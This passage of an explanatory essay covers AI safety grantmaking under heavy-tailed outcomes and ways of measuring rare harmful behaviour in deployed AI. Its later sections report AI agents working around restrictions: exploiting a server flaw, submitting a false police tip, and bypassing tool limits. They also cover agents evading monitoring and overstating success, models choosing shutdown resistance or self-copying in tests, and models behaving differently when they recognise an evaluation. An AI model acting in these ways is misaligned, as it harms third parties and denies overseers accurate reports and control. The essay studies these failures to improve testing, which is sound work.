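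Finally, they recommend problems that are neither settled nor hopeless, because others have already made the easy gains in settled areas and nobody can tell whether they are making progress in hopeless ones. Inventing a way to measure a vague, hopeless problem can make it workable, so that many other people can contribute. They also suggest keeping a list of ideas that don't work yet and checking it again as AI improves.

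*Hits-based giving*, a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), makes a similar case for philanthropy in general. Karnofsky was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. The essay compares two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Their expected values are equal, so risk alone is no reason to prefer either.

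Karnofsky thought that the best opportunities would often be risky, and pointed to past successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that helped to start the Green Revolution, which is often credited with saving more than a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky admitted that such examples may reflect survivorship bias, but replied that they come from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists. This is a reasonable argument that very large successes happen, but much weaker evidence about how often they do. AI safety also has no success of comparable size that everyone accepts.

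The essay concludes that a funder looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or a high chance of success. It also recommends letting a few well-informed people make decisions, because a large committee tends to choose what nobody objects to. Wang's finding about papers with one enthusiastic reviewer doesn't support this last recommendation, but Wang didn't measure the rare successes that Karnofsky has in mind.

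### What funders' records show

*How many hits does hits-based giving get?* responded to Karnofsky's essay by proposing a study of that question. The closest thing to an answer for AI safety is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), which searched online for the results of 23 grants about two years after the fund made them. The fund mostly backed small, speculative projects, including some outside AI safety.

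| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations, and they accounted for 40% of the money. If the six grants with little information had all succeeded, the success rate would be 74%. Some of them may well have succeeded, because Sempere contacted a few grantees who seemed to have produced nothing and found they had unpublished or hard-to-find work.

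The review rates grants against expectations, so it doesn't measure how large the successes were. A grant can exceed modest expectations and still be worth little. For example, Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 in the two years after it, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But its value depends on whether any viewers became researchers or donors, which Sempere calls uncertain and hard to measure.

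Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first, but suggests it might show the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The success rate alone isn't enough to determine this. If 5% of such grants are enormous successes, a sample of 23 has a 31% chance of containing none, so the review could look much the same whether or not the fund's approach was working.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) tries to measure the size of one success. Manifund gives budgets to individuals, who choose which projects to support. In August 2023, some of them gave $143,000 to Timaeus, then a planned six-month project to study how neural networks develop during training. In 2026, Timaeus merged into Resolution, an organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

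Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that sum, or $32 million, which is 53 times the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023. By this measure, the original $143,000 is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund has spent on all such grants. We would expect this if a few grants account for most of the value, but the result would fall below $5.2 million if Timaeus deserved less than about 14% of the credit for Resolution's grant, rather than 20%.

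More importantly, the calculation measures how much money a project later raised, which depends on other funders' opinions. A project can attract more money because early funding made it look promising, just as songs in the Music Lab experiment attracted more downloads because they already had some. The calculation also doesn't account for growth in the field's total funding. If that grew tenfold over those three years, even an average grantee would show a tenfold return.

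Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) lists other successes, including a $7,200 grant for five weeks of work by Rob Long, who later founded an organisation that studies AI consciousness and has raised more than $2 million. Manifund says that "looking at a few successes can prove the value" of its programme. This is true if those successes are worth more than the whole programme cost and no other grant did comparable harm. But Manifund chose the examples with hindsight for a fundraising appeal, so they can't show how often its grants succeed.

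Independent evaluations of AI safety grantmakers are scarce. Giving What We Can writes in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it would have preferred to complete several in 2026. Its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund is now of little help to donors, because that fund has closed and the Transformative AI Fund has a different team.

### What training programmes can predict

The best recent data on people come from MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers under experienced mentors. Its 446 fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, and about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security. Roughly 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Timaeus. These totals don't show how much the best few fellows contributed. MATS staff have guessed that one to five fellows plausibly account for most of a cohort's impact.

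MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) tracks publications by cohort. In one of the older cohorts, 26 of 42 alumni had published at least one paper since the programme, and the median number of papers was one. The analysis gives only mean citations, about 33 in that cohort, so it doesn't show how concentrated citations were.

It is hard to tell from an application who will do well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts, or correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6. These figures could be too high, because MATS fitted each cohort's model to only 55 to 67 people and didn't test it on others. They could also understate how well applications distinguish strong applicants from weak ones,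 because the data exclude everyone MATS rejected, probably including most of the weak applicants.

Some measures that sound relevant told MATS almost nothing about how fellows would perform. A coding test predicted which applicants MATS admitted but not how well they performed, according to its overview of these analyses (MATS, 2026). Fellows also write a research plan during the programme, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) found correlations of only −0.04 to 0.08 between reviewers' scores for the plans and later publications. The most recent cohorts had had little time to publish, but the correlation was just as weak in the oldest of the three cohorts.

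Even a perfect forecast of the mentors' ratings would not predict safety impact. The ratings run from about 1 to 10, so they cannot capture a 100-fold difference in impact between two fellows. Most respondents to an alumni survey had jobs in AI safety, but MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and treats the results as an upper bound.

### Why a large apparent advantage shrinks

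If a funder estimates that a project is worth 100 times as much as the typical one, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because ordinary projects that have been overestimated outnumber exceptional ones.

We can calculate by how much if the true values are lognormal and the errors multiply them by a random lognormal factor. On a log scale, the variance of the estimates is then the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. The best guess for a project's true log value is

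typical log value + k × (estimated log value − typical log value)

where k is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences. If half the variance is error, k is 0.5. An estimate of 100 times the typical value is 2 on a base-10 log scale. Halving it gives 1, so the project's true value is as likely to be above 10 times the typical value as below it.

The table shows the result for other amounts of error. The last column compares the project's expected value with the average project's, assuming that true values have σ = 2. At that σ, the average is 7.4 times the median, so it is a harder standard.

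| Share of variance that is error | Median true value, compared with the typical project | Expected value, compared with the average project |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 times | 13.5 times |
| 25% | 32 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.3 |

If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change the ranking and only reduces how much more a funder should be willing to pay for the top project. But if some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking can change. A speculative project that looks 100 times better than the typical one, with 75% of the variance due to error, has a median true value of 3.2 times the typical project's. A better-understood project that looks only 10 times better, with 25% of the variance due to error, has a median true value of 5.6 times the typical project's.

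The result also depends on the shape of the tail. If true values instead follow the 80/20 power law, and error still accounts for half the variance of the log estimates, the project that looks 100 times better is probably more than 40 times better. A very high estimate is more believable under a power law because extreme values are more common. The choice between a lognormal and a power law made little difference to most decisions in earlier sections, but here it changes the answer fourfold.

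Nobody knows whether a lognormal or a power law better describes the impact of safety research, and the two can differ greatly at the top. SoGive, which studies the cost-effectiveness of charities, simulated data from a power law and fitted a lognormal to all but the top 1%. At the 99.9th percentile, the power law's value was 189 times the lognormal's. For the 80/20 power law, the ratio would be smaller but still large, at about 16.

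Citation data suggest that highly cited researchers are likely to stay well ahead of their peers, but by a much smaller factor. Hendrycks and Woodside followed researchers who published their first lead-author paper at a top conference in 2015. The correlation between the logarithms of their citations for papers from 2016–17 and for papers from 2018–20 was 0.55. If the spread was the same in both periods, a researcher with 100 times the typical number of citations in the first period would usually have about 13 times the typical number in the second.

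### Research that does harm

The calculations so far assume that the worst a project can do is fail. *Counterproductive Altruism: The Other Heavy Tail* (Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea, 2020) disputes this, arguing that the usual reasons for expecting some charitable projects to do enormous good are also reasons for expecting some to do enormous harm. For example, a project that could change an important policy for the better might change it for the worse.

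One of their arguments is that someone who takes on an important problem may discourage a more competent person from attempting it. If the first person fails where the other would have succeeded, the harm is as large as the success would have been. This crowding out is more likely in a small field, where funders may regard a problem as covered once one group is working on it.

If harms can be very large, a funder can't judge a type of project by its best examples. Suppose that each project has a 5% chance of producing 100 units of value and a 2% chance of doing 200 units of harm, and otherwise does nothing. On average, the successes add 5 units per project and the harms subtract 4, leaving a net gain of 1. A group of 20 projects has a 67% chance of including no harmful ones, so a review of the group would usually miss the risk of harm. Karnofsky recommends considering the worst plausible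 case as well as the best, which helps if funders can imagine how a project might go wrong.

It can be hard to agree even on whether a project did good or harm, as with research on training models from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model is trained to predict which they prefer, and the first is trained to produce answers the second rates highly. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

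Supporters see reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a major safety advance. It made models much better at following instructions, and developers could use it to teach them to refuse dangerous requests. Critics reply that it also made models much easier to sell. RLHF was part of the training of ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 encouraged companies to invest heavily in more powerful AI. Hendrycks and Woodside had already warned that training on human preferences can improve general capabilities along with safety, because people prefer smarter models.

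The disagreement is mainly about what would have happened without the method. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop it, argued in 2023 that its overall effect had been positive. On this view, researchers needed to solve the simple version of the problem before they could study harder ones, and companies would soon have found other ways to make models useful. If so, the method sped up commercial progress only slightly. But if ChatGPT's success brought dangerous systems forward by years, the harm could outweigh the benefit. The method is probably the most widely used product of safety research, so a retrospective of the field could find a large gain or a large loss depending on which view it accepts.

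Training researchers involves a similar uncertainty. In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, three respondents said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them described work at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. Three people are a small share of the alumni, but that doesn't measure their effect. They might have accelerated a leading company's models or made that company more careful.

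Hendrycks and Woodside suggest that researchers measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety. For example, models tend to get better at detecting unusual images as they get better at recognising ordinary ones. A method makes safety progress relative to capabilities only if it improves detection by more than its effect on recognition would predict. This test is useful for measuring direct effects, but not for predicting whether a safer product will attract more investment.

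### Concentrate, spread or stage

A funder can give most of its money to the projects it rates highest, divide the money among many projects, or start with small grants and continue only the most promising. The best choice depends on how well the funder can predict success, how quickly extra money becomes less useful to a project, and how much time is left.

Suppose the values of a large pool of projects are lognormal with σ = 2. A funder can divide its money equally among all of them or give ten times as much to each project in the top-rated tenth. The table, calculated with the same formula as for choosing researchers, shows how accurate the funder's ratings must be for concentrating the money to produce more value.

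| Ten times the money multiplies a project's value by | The top-rated tenth must be better than average by a factor of | Minimum correlation between ratings and true value (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | any above 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.64 |

If half the variance in the funder's estimates is error, the correlation is about 0.71, and concentration is the better choice in every row. Noisy estimates therefore weaken the case for concentration but don't necessarily defeat it. With a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, as in the MATS data, whether to concentrate depends on how quickly returns diminish. The case for concentration also depends on the true values being very unequal. With σ = 1, the minimum correlations double, and in the last row even perfect ratings wouldn't justify concentration.

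The best policy usually lies between these extremes. In the third row, for instance, a project with twice the expected value of another should get four times as much money.

A small research team can rarely make good use of ten times its budget at once, which favours spreading funding across several teams. The field as a whole may also have diminishing returns. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers at major AI conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. If the total value of this research grows with the square root of the number of papers, an additional paper in 2025 was worth about a sixth as much as one in 2020. But new AI systems create new problems to study, so the decline may be much smaller.

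When nobody can predict which approach will work, spreading funding also lets people try many approaches at once and reduces the damage if the funder's favourite idea is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute supports quite varied alignment research. In one project, it says, Stanford researchers are testing a new training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict. Manifund spreads decisions as well as money, arguing that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows of only a few good opportunities.

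Staged funding is meant to improve a funder's predictions before it spends most of its money. Suppose a funder has 100 units of money and 55 candidate projects, again with σ = 2. Each project costs 10 units, including 1 for a first stage, and is worth nothing unless completed. The funder's initial ratings correlate at 0.3 with true value on a log scale. If it pays for the ten top-rated projects in full, they will be worth about as much as 21 average projects. If it first pays for the initial stage of all 55, it can afford to complete only five.

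Those five will be worth about 29 average projects if the first stage raises the correlation to 0.7, about 20 if it raises it to 0.5, and about 13 if it reveals nothing new. Staging is therefore valuable only when early results are quite informative. Early results can't show some things, such as whether a theory will apply to AI systems that don't exist yet.

Each review takes time, so staging is less useful when little time is left. In the favourable case, staging increases the total value by about 39%. If a project's value falls in proportion to the time lost, a six-month delay cancels this gain when about 21 months remain. Manifund cites a forecast in which the leading AI company has a lead of only three months when it fully automates its own research, and argues that starting a safety project three months earlier could be very valuable. On this view, a funder should commit its money quickly,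 spreading it if it can't tell which projects are best and concentrating it if it can. With a decade left, the funder could stage its grants and train researchers who will choose better projects later.

A funder can avoid some of the delay by letting teams keep working during a review. Manifund's proposed 2026 programme would give each of its grantmakers a starting budget of $100,000, and more to those who make promising grants. The Transformative AI Fund usually gives less than $150,000 and expects larger funders to support the projects that succeed. This splits the stages among several funders, which works only if the later funders judge the results themselves. If they treat an earlier grant as proof of quality, their decisions add no information about whether the project deserves more money.

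The prospect of much more money strengthens the case for small early grants. EA Funds cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropic spending, and argues that there are too few organisations to use it well. If so, extra money for existing organisations will soon have sharply diminishing returns, and a $25,000 grant that starts a new one could be worth far more than the same amount given to an established group. If the money doesn't arrive, many new organisations may run out of funds just as they become useful.

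### Incentives against ambitious work

A common complaint is that these choices matter less in practice because funders and researchers have strong reasons to avoid ambitious work that may fail. Karnofsky feared that grant staff who expected to justify grants in public would reject good ideas that were hard to explain. Open Philanthropy therefore had other staff write the public explanation after decision-makers had approved the basic case for a grant.

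Administrative trouble can discourage unusual grants, although an unusual grant is not necessarily an ambitious one. The Long-Term Future Fund is a recent example. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head writes that many of the most exciting grants also created the most legal risk for the fund's parent organisation, and that this came to affect which grants seemed worth considering. Some of these grants would have gone to individuals, companies or policy-related work.

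Researchers face similar pressure. Hendrycks and Woodside report that the median graduate student at a leading university publishes two lead-author papers at top conferences in five or six years. A failed two-year project could therefore halve a student's publication record when early success matters most. Even finished work may be rejected. When the NIPS machine-learning conference had two committees assess the same papers in 2014, each rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. A student who needs a publication soon has good reason to submit several modest papers instead of one ambitious one.

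The complaint suggests that funders see too few ambitious projects to find out whether they are better on average. They may not be, since some are unlikely to work and others could do harm. Reviewing failures in public would help funders learn, but could discourage people from taking risks. Sempere kept the grant-by-grant assessments private partly because a negative public review could hurt researchers who had taken a reasonable risk. A funder could instead publish results for groups of grants, and promise further support to researchers who stop a failing project early and explain what they learned. HHMI's two years of funding for the investigators it dropped served a similar purpose.

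Funders can also discourage ambitious projects by each waiting for another to pay, which Manifund calls "funder chicken". A project that several funders like may then run out of money before any of them acts. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that the Long-Term Future Fund is using to distribute some of its remaining money, tries to prevent this by splitting a project's cost among the funders who want to support it. Each pays in proportion to how much it is giving away, so none saves money by waiting for the others.

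## Rare harmful behaviour in widely used AI products

In a product with a huge number of users, rare failures can matter as much as the rare successes in most of the earlier cases, and ordinary testing will probably miss them. Suppose an AI assistant gives a harmful reply once in 100 million uses. At a billion uses a day, it would give about ten harmful replies daily. A test of 10,000 uses would have a 0.01% chance (10,000 divided by 100 million) of finding one.

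A product can pass a test with no failures and still fail often in wide use. If n randomly chosen uses produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of n clean results is e^(−3), or about 5%. After 10,000 clean uses, that limit is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300,000 failures a day in a product used a billion times a day. An evaluator would need about 300 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 million uses.

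Safety training makes harmful replies rare but may not eliminate them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs, which developers then make unlikely through further training. As harmful replies become rarer, larger tests are needed to find those that remain.

### Forecasting failures from a small test

An ordinary test records only whether each reply was harmful, so a query that produces a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries usually looks the same as one that never does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the difference between such queries to forecast failures that hadn't yet appeared. Their method has four steps:

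1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that the model's reply shows the harmful behaviour. The evaluator can sample many replies to the same query or, for one particular harmful sentence, calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
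4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. Converting the score at that point back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of a few standard patterns. The line implies that

−ln p = K × n^(−d)

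where p now refers to the riskiest of n queries, and K and d are positive numbers from the fit. The power law is therefore in −ln p. The risk itself can't follow a power law indefinitely, because no probability exceeds 1.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each have a probability p of at least 1 in 10,000 of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least 1 in 1,000. When n, the number of queries from which the riskiest is taken, rises tenfold from 100 to 1,000, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 100,000 queries will have a p of about 2%, and the riskiest of a million about 5%. The test itself would probably produce no harmful replies.

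### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models would give instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using 100,000 AI-written queries for each substance. They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to the model. Some answers involved the model seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

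For comparison, they fitted a lognormal distribution to −ln p across all the test queries, instead of extrapolating from the ten riskiest. The table converts their average log-scale errors into factors.

| What they forecast | Error using the ten riskiest queries | Error using the lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| p for the riskiest misuse query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of misuse queries with p above a threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
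| Chance of at least one harmful reply to misuse queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a harmful choice | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

In the first row, 28% of the forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The lognormal did badly partly because ordinary queries, which make up most of any test, mainly determined its shape. The comparison is therefore good evidence against extrapolating from typical queries, but it doesn't show which distribution the risk follows.

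The forecasts covered up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. A product used a billion times a day handles a million times as many queries as a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend that far, but nobody has checked it at that scale. A line fitted to only ten points also depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test.

### Newer methods

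*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The share of these replies that contained misbehaviour was the forecast. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three model releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale.

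That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more useful when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predicting the direction correctly 84% of the time. The worst forecast was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies but the forecast was 1.7, mostly because the simulation didn't fully match the real product.

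Replaying conversations is also unlikely to find the rarest failures. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approached rare events in stages. They started with random prompts, kept those with the most extreme responses, generated variations on them and repeated the process. If each stage keeps the top tenth, eight stages reach an event with a probability of one in 100 million (0.1⁸), using thousands of tests instead of hundreds of millions.

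Eshra and colleagues used this method to measure how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long replies. Length suits the method because a reply can be somewhat too long, whereas many harmful actions either happen or don't. The estimates varied substantially with the source of the random prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

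### When real use differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. This is the method's assumption that fails most easily, because some users look for failures on purpose. Suppose that one use in 100,000 is an attempt to get dangerous help and that 1% of these attempts succeed. At a billion uses a day, that is 100 successes a day, ten times as many as in the opening example. A random test of 10,000 uses would have a 90% chance of containing no attempts. Attackers also learn from refusals and change their approach, so even a test based on last month's attacks may understate the risk.

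Agents break the assumption in another way, because one session can involve hundreds of actions. If each action has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing harm, a session of 500 actions has about a 0.5% chance of doing harm. An early action can also change the situation the agent faces later, which a test of single replies doesn't reproduce.

Some bad behaviour by agents isn't rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% included severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% included severe cases of overstating success. At that rate, a random sample of 200 sessions has a 98% chance of containing at least one case of a given kind, so a developer can find such cases without extrapolating.

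Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, which can make them look either safer or more harmful than they are in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of sessions from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or not, changed its behaviour substantially. A model may therefore do badly in a test because it misunderstands the task.

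### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. Anthropic judged the real-world impact so far to be minimal.

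One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a tip claiming it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

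The tip did little harm because the police filtered it out. The same action on a site without a filter could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Evaluators who score only the harm that occurred would count the tip as minor and miss that risk. Harm per incident may be heavy-tailed, though nobody has enough data on AI incidents to know. If it is, a run of minor incidents is weak evidence that the average harm is low.

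The report is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a measure of how often it does. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools work reliably. The tools blocked every case in the report, but that doesn't show how well they would handle kinds of action nobody has seen yet.

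Even when the number of transcripts is known, the rate depends on which ones the analyst counts. Anthropic had earlier disclosed more serious incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the company found the first three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. After a wider search, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts the total at four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million.

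Neither rate would be a good forecast for ordinary users. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet although it had been told it was in a simulation. The tests therefore created some of the danger they were meant to measure, as with the safety projects that might do harm. One model attacked the same company's website in four separate runs. Failures with a shared cause tend to occur together, so a developer could see none for months and then several at once.

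### Dividing the testing effort

Because a small share of tasks accounts for most use, a developer can cover most uses by testing relatively few tasks. Exposure is only part of the risk, however. The expected harm from a kind of use is

number of uses × failure rate × harm per failure

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures how likely a response is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

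Suppose a developer can run 10,000 tests and wants to estimate the total harm from the two kinds of use in this table.

| | Common uses | Rare uses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all uses | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm per failure | 1 unit | 10,000 units |
| Share of total harm | 9% | 91% |
| Tests if the developer follows use | 9,990 | 10 |
| Tests for the most precise estimate | about 900 | about 9,100 |

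If the developer allocates tests in proportion to use, the ten tests of rare uses have a 1% chance of showing a failure, and the standard error of the harm estimate is about nine times the true total. The last row follows a standard rule from survey sampling. For rare failures, the rule makes the number of tests for each type of use proportional to share of uses × harm per failure × √(failure rate). This allocation reduces the standard error to about a third of the true total. The developer must then weight the results for each type by its real share of uses, or the estimate will greatly exaggerate the harm.

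The best division of tests depends heavily on a guess about severity. If a failure in the rare uses did only 100 units of harm, those uses should get about 9% of the tests instead of 91%. A developer can start with a rough division, revise it as failures appear, and keep some tests for a random sample of all uses in case they have missed a harmful one. Testing common uses also helps the developer fix minor faults that affect many people, a benefit that the estimate of total harm doesn't include.

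Oversampling isn't enough when a failure is extremely rare even within a dangerous kind of use. If it occurs once in 100 million such uses, 9,100 random tests would almost certainly miss it. The developer should then devote most of its testing effort for that use to red-teaming, in which people and models deliberately search for failures. Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will occur, so it complements random testing.

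Forecasts can help direct the search. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between spending a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model and spending it on fewer queries from an expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was better more often. When one option would uncover more than 100 times as much risk as the other, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

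Some of the budget should go on monitoring after release, when the developer can see what users actually ask. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation after replying. With Claude Fable 5, this method caught 94% of the high-priority cases that a stronger classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

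However, a 1% false-positive rate across a billion daily conversations would produce ten million false alarms a day, far too many for people to read. The assessments therefore include a priority score so that reviewers can start with the conversations most likely to matter.

A gradual release gives the developer time to review rare failures. If a product is used a million times a day, a failure that occurs on average once in 2.3 million uses has a 95% chance of appearing within a week, and far fewer people are exposed to it than at a billion uses a day. But the failure is useful as a warning only if someone recognises it, and the false murder tip was in the police's own records for 81 days.
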